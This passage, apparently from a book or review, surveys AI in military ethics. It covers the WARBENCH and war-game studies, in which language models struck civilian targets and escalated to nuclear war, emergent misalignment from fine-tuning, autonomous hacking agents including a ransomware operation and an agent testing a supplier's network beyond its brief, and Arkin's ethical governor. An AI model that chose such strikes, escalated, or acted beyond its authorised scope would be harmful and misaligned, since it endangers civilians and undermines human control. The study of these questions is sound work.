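The nearest public evidence concerns EdgeRunner 20B, a small model that its makers fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on most of its makers' military tests, with almost no loss on general tests. The general tests included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Training on insecure code had made GPT-4o 19.5 percentage points worse on TruthfulQA, so the absence of a loss in EdgeRunner is mildly reassuring.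 FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for EdgeRunner's maker, found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that it refused 96.7 percent of a set of sensitive queries from army veterans, while the model it was fine-tuned from refused 97.0 percent.

None of this rules out emergent misalignment. EdgeRunner is much smaller than the models in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect, and TruthfulQA does not include the kind of open-ended questions that revealed GPT-4o's misalignment. Military manuals also differ from covertly flawed code as training data because their purpose is explicit.

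The control with the security course suggests what an army should look for in its own data. If it trains a model on old strike plans that record why each target was lawful and what the planners did to protect civilians, the examples show a careful officer at work. If the plans list only targets and munitions, and some of the targets were plainly civilian, the examples fit an officer who doesn't take that care. It is unknown whether a model would pick up the difference, but an army could find out by fine-tuning one copy on each kind of plan and asking both the same unrelated questions. The effect might be small. Most of the experiments used artificial examples, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on human-written text led to broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

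### Knowing the laws of war and applying them

General-purpose models already answer questions about military rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics. The best, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0, got 95.4 percent right, and the worst got 81.1 percent. One question is about the main constraint on attacking a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer restates the rules of proportionality and precautions, so a model can pick it by recognising those rules, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

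Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing conduct in *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. The scenarios included human shields and military positions next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the rules into checklists, which AI models used to mark the answers.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Lawful recommendations | Legal limits identified |
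|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop. They often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas and gave no sign of having identified these as protected. The large models' mistakes were subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several aims. Models that identified more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, so most violations seem to come from failing to identify a rule. Refusing more often did not mean following the law more closely. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more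 than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but its advice was less lawful when it did answer.

Small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer on board. Engineers often compress a model to fit such a computer by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its share of lawful recommendations fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. The compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to decide, far more than the five seconds the researchers allowed for combat.

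Two problems call for some caution about the exact scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the judges, and all three finished in the top four. Li and colleagues also date their tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, and do not explain the discrepancy. The gap between large and small models is probably too wide for either problem to explain, but the ranking among the large models is less certain.

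### Simulated wars

In a war, unlike in a quiz, each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. Drinkall simulated an air war among six invented countries, all run by the same language model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. He ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

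Drinkall used four measures. The first counts the strikes on civilian targets in each simulation, and the second counts those on dual-use targets. For the other two, he used real attacks to assign each such target an expected number of civilian deaths, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The third measure is the average expected deaths per strike that a model chose, and the fourth is the average for the worst strike in each simulation.

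Gemini 2.5 attacked civilian targets in 16.7 percent of simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 percent. Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Llama 3.47. All three also chose about 15 to 17 strikes on dual-use targets, which can be lawful but require a judgement of proportionality. Expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

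The models avoided civilian targets, but not reliably. Six countries taking up to three actions per turn for 14 turns can make up to 252 choices per simulation. If they used all of those choices and picked at random, they would hit about 42 civilian targets. Even Llama 3.1 chose civilian targets only about a twelfth that often.

The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini 2.5 chose about 27, all in just five of its 30 simulations, an average of more than five in each. Llama 3.1 averaged about five in each of the 20 simulations where it chose any. One attack on civilians may have made others more likely, perhaps because each country received a summary of what the others had done. If so, a planner that behaves well at the start of a war could behave much worse once the enemy has committed atrocities.

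A language model, like a person, can answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. GPT-4o, which appears in both Drinkall's simulations and the multiple-choice test, answered 95.4 percent of the questions on military law correctly but chose to strike civilian targets in about a third of the simulated wars.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In a small share of turns, the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents.

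| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes two cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, both because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini 3 Flash reached it once, deliberately, by the fourth turn. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing badly.

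GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. The same model played both, so its training had not changed. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different plots, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 still used moral language under deadlines, even though it showed less restraint. In one of these games, it described a nuclear attack as "strictly limited to military targets".

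### What a menu of actions can show

Simulations of this kind are useful for comparing models because each model faces the same situation and options. They can also prove that a behaviour is possible. A buyer who had heard that Llama 3.1 would never propose bombing a refugee camp could disprove that claim with a few simulations.

These war games are poor at predicting how often something would happen in a real war. Half of the options in Drinkall's game were strikes, which he says may have encouraged aggression. A list with five strikes and 25 kinds of negotiation might have produced far fewer strikes. In Payne's games, no model backed down, even though the menu offered many ways to do so. But every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a model playing to win has little reason to surrender.

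A menu also removes much of the difficulty of real targeting. Drinkall's list labelled a hospital as a hospital, whereas an officer may have only a blurred picture of a roof. The simulations tested whether a model avoids civilian targets it has been told about, so a model could score perfectly and still fail to recognise an unlabelled hospital. The model also had to choose from the list, whereas an officer can propose a different plan.

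Neither Drinkall nor Payne had people play the same games, so their results cannot show whether the models behaved worse than human commanders would. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were older and the experts knew that nobody would die, but comparing models with people is more informative than testing models alone.

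### Agents built to break into computers

Companies hire *penetration testers* to break into their computers and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Language models can now do much of this work as *agents*, programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps toward it. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*). Anthropic restricted public access to the model.

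Such agents have also attacked real organisations. Happe and colleagues describe a July 2026 case called JadePuffer as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. In ransomware operations, attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Someone also used freely available agent software to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Blame is fairly easy to assign when people send an agent to commit a crime, even if they had no part in the individual steps.

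Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the harm. Suppose a company hires someone to test its payroll system, and the tester's agent finds a connection to a supplier's network and continues testing there. The tester launched the agent but did not choose that step. One firm made the language model, another wrote the software that turned it into an agent, and the client may have described the limits of the test badly. Happe and colleagues argue that responsibility in such cases spreads across all these parties, whereas with older tools, which did only what the operator specified, it usually stayed with the operator. They recommend that designers build in limits that stop agents from taking certain harmful steps without a person's authorisation. A firm that left out such a limit would then be an obvious candidate for blame.

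An important similarity between these agents and autonomous weapons is that a person sets the goal and the software chooses what to attack. The comparison works best for language models that plan operations, because they too can choose a course of action that nobody foresaw. It works less well for drones like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, whose software matches shapes to a list of targets. That software can mistake a playground for a fuel depot, but it cannot choose to attack a different city to serve the goal better.

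Physical weapons and software agents also differ in how much harm they could do. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a physical weapon eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, so a single one out of control is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. A software agent needs neither and can copy itself. But the owners of a computer network can often repair the damage from an intrusion, while a drone strike may kill people within seconds of a wrong choice.

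## Programming the laws of war into a weapon

Engineers can write the rules into a separate program that checks every attack against them, rather than relying on a model to learn lawful conduct from examples. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the best-known design of this kind. Communications of the ACM reported that he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year, $300,000 grant, but that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system.

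Arkin calls the central part an *ethical governor*, a software component that blocks a weapon's proposed action if it breaks encoded rules. The name comes from the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the weapons and the separate software that looks for targets.

### From proposed attack to permission to fire

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) run the governor on a simulated drone. They based the scenario loosely on the US military's decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The drone flies a fixed route and may attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside kill zones marked in its orders. It finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in one of these zones.

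The drone's control software first proposes an action. In these simulations it proposes to attack every enemy it identifies, so any restraint has to come from the governor.

The governor then turns sensor readings, maps and orders into a list of statements about the scene. Here the list includes the statements that the drone has identified its target, that the target is in a kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark (the program classifies the cemetery as one).

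Next, the governor compares the list with its constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the *rules of engagement*, the orders that set out when a force may or must use its weapons. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and specify what the drone must attack on this mission. Each constraint has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical form for the computer. For example, one prohibition applies whenever the drone has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

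Let *D* mean that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. Let each *F* be a prohibition that applies and each *O* an obligation that applies, and let *P* mean that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. Once a person has authorised the mission, the drone may fire only if

*D* ∧ ¬*F*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*F*ₘ ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *P*

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true only if the drone has identified the target, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the civilian harm is acceptable. At the funeral one prohibition applies, so the formula is false even though the drone has orders to attack enemy soldiers. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

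The drone needs an obligation before it can fire, which makes it more restricted than a soldier, who may often shoot at an enemy without a specific order. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that this helps to assign responsibility, because every permitted shot can be traced to an instruction that one person wrote and another accepted.

If the drone passes every test except *P*, the governor estimates collateral damage. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If even the best combination would do too much damage for a target of that importance, the drone does not fire.

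### Overrides, mistakes and the operator's signature

A person can override the governor in either direction. One operator can stop an attack at once, without giving a reason. To permit an attack that the governor has blocked, the operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and two people must each send a separate code. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to build the weapon without the option to permit blocked attacks.

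The override formula has a flaw, at least if engineers apply it literally. It reverses the governor's output, so "fire" becomes "hold" and "hold" becomes "fire". Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack. If an ambulance then arrives and the governor changes its output to "hold", the override, still on, turns that into "fire". The requirement for two codes ought to prevent this, but a separate stop signal that nothing can reverse would be safer.

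Another component, the *ethical adaptor*, restricts the drone after mistakes. After each strike, it compares the damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage was significantly worse, the adaptor adds points to a running score, which Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the score rises, the drone loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score of 100, it loses all of them and can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people review the mission or an operator overrides the restriction.

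In their example, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths add 2 points, underestimating casualties adds 50, and underestimating damage to buildings adds 25. The factor of 0.75 is for a mission of medium importance. The helicopter can no longer use its bombs, so it attacks its next target with missiles. More civilians die, the score reaches 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon.

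Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions. But two features of the design would remain even with better numbers. The adaptor itself counts only unexpected harm, so a strike that killed thirty civilians as predicted would add nothing to the score unless someone complained. Important missions also get a lower factor. The same bombing would score 38.5 on a mission of high importance, so the drone would keep its weapons longest where its commanders were already most willing to accept civilian deaths.

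The last component, the *responsibility advisor*, works before take-off. Operators enter their name, military identity number and date of last training, then pick a mission that a commander has approved. The program shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with news stories about similar cases, and the operator must accept each one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

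### What the demonstrations tested

The funeral simulation tested whether the governor would correctly apply a rule to facts the simulator supplied, including that the people were enemy soldiers and that the ground was a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not identify targets this accurately in most situations, but they assume that later technology will.

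Their test of the responsibility advisor was equally limited. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and checked that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, the funeral and a helicopter attack in which a pilot received orders to kill a wounded man. They left it to later experiments to test whether such advice makes operators follow the law more closely.

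Even so, the funeral case shows how much depends on translating a law into a rule. The law of war protects cultural property, but it does not generally forbid attacking soldiers near it, provided the attack is proportionate and the attacker takes precautions. The encoded rule is stricter, which may be a good choice, but an enemy who discovered it could use cemeteries for protection. A programmer could as easily have made the rule too lax. Arkin and colleagues note that badly worded rules of engagement have already caused unnecessary deaths among human soldiers, and they place great responsibility on whoever translates the rules for a machine.

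The governor's answer also depends on whether its list of facts is complete. If the map leaves out a hospital, the list will too, and the prohibition on attacking it will not apply. The governor can then permit the drone to fire, unless designers add a rule about missing information. Arkin and colleagues write that a weapon "can only err on the side of not firing" if its operators cannot permit attacks that the governor has blocked. This is true of operator errors, but an error in the map can still lead the weapon to fire when it should not.

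### Telling civilians from combatants

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, attacked the whole approach in *Saying "No!" to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), while Arkin defended it in the same volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Sharkey argued that no available sensor could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant, and that even a perfect sensor would not be enough because programmers have no usable definition of a civilian to give the machine. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians essentially as people who are not combatants, and applying that definition takes common sense and an understanding of the situation.

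A farmer may lawfully be attacked while he is burying a bomb beside a road. If he is ploughing the next morning and has stopped taking part in the fighting, he is protected again. His neighbour, digging a drainage ditch beside the same road, was protected all along. Each case involves a man working the ground with a tool, so to set *D* to true only for the first, the software has to determine what the man is doing and why.

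Arkin replies that machines will eventually do better than soldiers at this, because they can use more kinds of sensor, process data faster and combine views from many places. A robot also has no need to defend itself, so if it is unsure about a man by the road, it can move closer for a better look, taking a risk that a frightened soldier might not. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by a campaign group that Sharkey helped to found, raises the question of whether machines might match or surpass people in some circumstances, even if not in all. A battle between warships far from any shipping lane would be a plausible example.

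Since 2010, better models have weakened part of Sharkey's objection. Image software now recognises vehicles and people much more reliably, and language models can use context in ways that no program could then. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best model identified most of the legal limits in written accounts of military situations. It would be hard to argue today that software simply lacks the common sense to apply the rules.

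The written accounts, however, stated what was happening. A drone over the road has only video of a man digging, and a better model cannot extract a fact that the video does not contain. The man may be hiding his purpose, or the enemy may have dressed its fighters as farmers. The program can also be confident and wrong, as the US Air Force's missile-recognition software was. The governor would have passed such estimates directly into *D*. In Li's tests, small models that fit on board a drone also did far worse than the large ones.

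### Weighing deaths against military advantage

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is minimizing incidental damage once someone has decided that an attack is justified, for example by choosing a smaller bomb. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth the expected damage.

Arkin's software addresses the easy problem. In another of his team's simulations, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on the other and an occupied taxi nearby. The program tests release points one by one and rejects any from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, an option that a planner in a hurry might have missed.

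People made the hard judgment before the simulation ran, by filling in a table that sets how much expected collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. At the lowest level, the drone may fire only if no collateral damage is expected, and at the highest it may fire even if a great deal is expected. The values are hypothetical, and a lawyer could object to any of them. Once someone has fixed them, the software can apply them consistently, but it cannot determine that hitting the convoy did not justify the harm to the people in the taxi.

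Military advantage also changes faster than a table can be updated. A convoy due to deliver shells at noon may matter very little if the battle ends at eleven. A commander who hears the news can cancel the strike, but a drone without a radio link will still act on the level of necessity set at take-off.

Better models help with the easy problem because they can estimate blast damage more accurately and count people in more buildings. A language model could also give a reasoned opinion on the hard problem, which is deciding how many deaths are excessive. But testing that opinion requires a correct answer to compare it with, and experienced commanders and lawyers disagree about what it is. A model trained on their past decisions would learn roughly what they tend to accept, along with their common mistakes.

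### Conflicts, gaps and learning machines

Rules can conflict. A lorry packed with explosives might be driving toward a crowded market and, for the next ten seconds, passing a small clinic. An attack now would damage the clinic, and an attack later would come too late. Arkin's governor always ranks prohibitions above obligations, so it would block the attack. Its designers have therefore decided in advance that it should hold fire in all such cases. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, Arkin and colleagues accept that breaking the laws of war might be justified when a catastrophe is imminent, but they leave that decision entirely to people. Here, an operator and a superior would have to read the warnings and send two codes within ten seconds, which they could hardly do.

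Programmed rules also cannot cover every situation. A programmer can encode raised hands and a white flag as signs of surrender, and the governor's algorithm treats a surrendered or wounded enemy as someone for friendly forces to take prisoner. But a soldier might instead kick away his rifle and lie down, or a crew might climb out of a tank and stand with their backs to the drone. If nobody foresaw the gesture, no prohibition applies, and the drone is still under orders to attack enemy soldiers. Robohub quotes Arkin defending his simple logic on the ground that the rules are "so explicit in many cases". That defence is fair for a marked hospital but much less so for soldiers who surrender in unforeseen ways.

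One response is to give the machine a richer vocabulary. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, extends the forms the US military already uses to give its people missions and limits, so that machines can process them and humans can still read them. This makes gaps easier to find and fill, but somebody still has to think of each case.

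A language model can deal with cases that nobody listed. If shown a tank crew with their backs turned, it might well suggest that they are surrendering. But using one as the governor would revive an objection that Arkin had designed his system to avoid. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the operator of a machine that learns cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, and so lacks the control needed to be fairly held responsible for it. He acknowledged that people can inspect and correct a machine's facts and rules when these are stored as symbols.

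Arkin and colleagues reply that their ethical components do not use the kind of machine learning that worries Matthias. The adaptor can change the constraints only between missions and in a form that people can read, and the operator learns of every change before the next mission. This is a good answer for the rules, but it does not cover how the drone identifies what it sees. Any modern version would rely on a trained neural network to identify soldiers and clinics, and nobody can tell from inspecting such a network how it will classify a new scene. The operator would therefore know exactly what the drone does once it identifies a clinic, but could not predict which buildings it will identify as clinics.

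The two objections are therefore hard to answer together. Learned models are the most promising answer to Sharkey's complaint about common sense, but each one makes the machine harder to predict in the way that Matthias described. A compromise is to let a learned model add reasons to hold fire but never remove one. Its unpredictable errors would then cause missed attacks, and the written rules would still apply in full.

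### A weapon that can only call off attacks

In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott base a proposal on that asymmetry. They distinguish "maximally-just" AI, which would apply the full law of war, as Arkin's system is meant to, from "minimally-just" AI. People choose a minimally-just weapon's target in the usual way, and its software looks only for clear signs of protected people or places, such as people surrendering or a red cross on a roof. If it finds one, it aborts the strike or steers the weapon away.

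This avoids most of the difficulties above, because the software does not need a general definition of a civilian or a way to weigh deaths against military advantage. Image models have also improved most at tasks like recognising a standard emblem. If the software fails to see a red cross, the missile hits the hospital, as it would have without the software.

The benefit of software that aborts attacks on protected places depends on how often people aim at them by mistake. Suppose an army launches 10,000 missiles, 50 of them at marked hospitals that the crews have mistaken for something else. If the software recognises 80 percent of the hospitals, it saves 40. If it also wrongly aborts 1 percent of the other attacks, the army loses about 100 lawful strikes, or two and a half for each hospital saved. Many commanders would accept that trade. But if crews relied on the software and checked less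 carefully, they might aim at 250 hospitals instead of 50. The software would miss 50 of those, as many as the more careful crews would have hit without it.

In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. The organisation had given American forces the hospital's coordinates, and a weapon programmed to check its target against those coordinates could have stopped the attack. Software that looked only for a red cross might not have stopped it. American investigators said the crew could not readily see such an emblem at night, though Médecins Sans Frontières pointed to its own flags on the roof.

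Most civilians carry no emblem, so this kind of software gives them little protection. It also gives the enemy a reason to paint red crosses on ammunition stores. Misusing the emblem is unlawful, but an army that suspected its opponent of doing so would be tempted to turn the software off. The proposal is still the easiest of these designs to justify, because it can be useful without solving the problems that make the more ambitious ones unworkable.

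### Measuring ethical performance

A buyer would have no agreed test for comparing such systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding the development of one through its ASIMOV programme, which opened in January 2024 with a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme produces benchmarks and does not build autonomous systems or their algorithms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*.

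The benchmarks are supposed to measure both how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. Scoring the two separately is sensible because a simple error rate could rank systems in the wrong order. A drone that makes one mistake in a thousand attacks on warships in the open ocean may be less capable than one that makes ten in a thousand in a crowded city. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended framework to technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that officials use to grade how close an invention is to practical use.

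In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. One went to a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, and another to a team led by Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Keller describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme, so the work would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet, and there is no public ASIMOV score for any weapon.

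Any measure the teams produce will itself be a proxy, and manufacturers will have a reason to design systems to score well on it. The measure should be most trustworthy for tasks such as recognising a marked hospital, where testers know the right answer. To grade a system on proportionality, testers would first have to agree on an answer, or else report how far human experts disagree and check whether the system's judgements fall within that range.

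## Whether correct conduct is enough: the case against delegating ethics

Suppose engineers solve every problem with encoding the laws of war and build a drone that attacks only lawful targets, recognises every surrender and never causes excessive civilian harm. Many philosophers would still object to using it. Their objections concern the reasons behind a killing, respect for the person killed, the loss of soldiers who can refuse, and the effect on the people who give the orders.

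### Moral judgement without a rulebook

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made one of the best-known of these objections in 2015. Part of it is about rules. The legal scholar John Danaher sets that part out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), roughly as follows:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
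2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So no weapon can exercise moral judgement.

Support for premise 2 comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes seem wrong when applied mechanically. A rule might require sentries to fire on any armed man who keeps walking toward a checkpoint after a warning. Someone then adds an exception for a man who is deaf, and another for a father with a rifle on his back who is carrying an injured child. Each exception is sensible, but the list never seems complete.

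Danaher replies to premise 1 that engineers can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of cases, so nobody has to write them down. This reply has become much stronger since 2015. No written list of moral principles determines every answer a large language model gives, yet the best model Li and colleagues tested identified most of the legal limits in written scenarios.

McDowell's target was a set of principles that a person could state and then apply mechanically. A defender of premise 1 might say that a trained network is still a code because it consists of fixed numbers and arithmetic, but nobody can read such principles from billions of numbers. A brain may also follow fixed physical laws, and few people conclude that humans therefore cannot judge.

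Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend a version of the argument that takes learned systems into account. They argue that experienced people notice what matters in a situation without applying a rule, and that no training could cover every factor that bears on a decision to kill. A targeting system might therefore identify enemy soldiers correctly but miss a reason to spare them. They add that if these abilities could be coded, developers would probably have done so already. This point is weak, since engineers have trained machines to do many things that nobody knew how to program.

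The point about training is better, but people have not experienced every possible case either. How well a person or a machine copes with an unfamiliar case matters more, and experiments can investigate that. The argument from rules therefore does not prove that learned systems cannot judge, though it is still a reason to expect that a drone with flawless conduct would be very hard to build.

### Acting for the right reasons

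The other part of the 2015 objection would apply even to a flawless drone. Its first premise is that whoever decides to kill in war ought to act for the right moral reasons. Its second is that a machine does not act for moral reasons, even when it does what a good person would do. The conclusion is that leaving the decision to a machine is wrong in some way, however good the results.

Purves and his co-authors support the first premise with imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys every law of war but cannot see why killing a civilian would be wrong. Another is a racist who enlisted to kill members of a group he hates, though he kills only those the law allows. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such men. The sociopath is more like a machine than the racist is, because neither the sociopath nor the machine feels hatred.

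Young (2022) replies in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal too. He argues that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to a soldier who might. This is a good answer to the case of the racist, but it is less convincing for the sociopath, whose fault is that he lacks good reasons.

Another reply is that the commander can supply the right reasons. *A case for "killer robots"* reports the philosopher Susanne Burri's argument that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, as long as a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. A commander who sends a drone against a tank column to protect a town has acted for a moral reason, and the drone carries out her decision. This reasoning works well for a short mission against a known enemy, but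 less well if the drone searches a province for a week, because it will then target people the commander never considered.

Danaher describes a case in which insisting on right reasons could lead to more wrong targets. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and makes mistakes, so he picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time. A machine that cannot act for moral reasons does so 5 percent of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets. Purves and his co-authors say that there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make such decisions, but they accept that a large enough difference in conduct could outweigh it.

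Reasons also matter because they affect what happens when conditions change. In *War and Technology*, French describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image software badly to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new pictures, the software labelled an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light. It was often right, and many graduate students who had studied machine learning trusted it until they learned that it relied on the background.

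A weapon could have a good record only because of a similar accident, and fail as soon as the army moved it somewhere else. That risk is an excellent reason to find out what a program responds to. But it concerns future mistakes, so it does not show that perfect conduct would be insufficient.

### Dignity and the enemy soldier

Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro have argued that no one should be killed unless a human has deliberated about it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, develops a related argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", not merely at a situation he is part of.

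Sparrow's first premise is that killing an enemy respects his humanity only if the killer recognises him as a person and considers whether it is permissible to attack him. His second premise is that nobody does this when an autonomous weapon chooses the victim. He concludes that such a killing is disrespectful even if the weapon never makes a mistake. Unlike most objections to autonomous weapons, this one applies to the killing of enemy soldiers as much as civilians.

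The best reply is that older weapons do not deliberate either. A gunner who shells a position 12 kilometres away does not know who is in it, and a landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that hardly anyone now thinks artillery is more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, who are themselves critics of autonomous weapons, acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a soldier.

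Artillery is a better example for defenders of autonomous weapons than the landmine, since many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, though largely because of the harm they do to civilians. A commander who orders artillery fire has at least decided to attack whoever is at a certain place, because she believes they are enemy soldiers. She decides almost the same thing when she sends an autonomous weapon against an armoured unit in a small area. But if she sends it into a city to look for men who seem hostile, she decides much less about the people who will die, and the comparison fails.

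Sparrow also sees a problem with the strongest form of his argument, which requires that the robot itself does the killing. He accepts that the robot may be only a tool with which a person kills. In that case, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, meaning what people in a society take the act to express. He thinks this is still enough to justify a ban. Conventions matter in war. An army that threw enemy corpses on a rubbish heap would wrong the dead, even though people in another culture might express respect differently.

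Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. They expect the horror of robots to fade, just as shoppers who disliked self-checkout machines got used to them. They concede that some people may now prefer a higher risk of being killed by humans to a lower risk of being killed by robots. If that preference proved strong and lasting, it would count in favour of Sparrow's ban. Their prediction may be right, but people can get used to being treated badly, so familiarity alone would not show that the treatment had become respectful.

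### Refusal and mercy

Commanders sometimes order attacks that should not happen, including some that the law permits. A soldier can refuse to carry them out, or can spare an enemy out of mercy, but a weapon built to carry out its instructions can do neither. If these premises are true, an army that replaces soldiers with such weapons loses a check on its own wrongdoing.

French gives an example from Somalia in 1992. Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine, received an order to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian district. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned toward it. His superiors told him over the radio to attack, and his own crews begged to fire first. Campbell refused, though he had no clear reason. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out and ran home. The enemy crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing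 in them.

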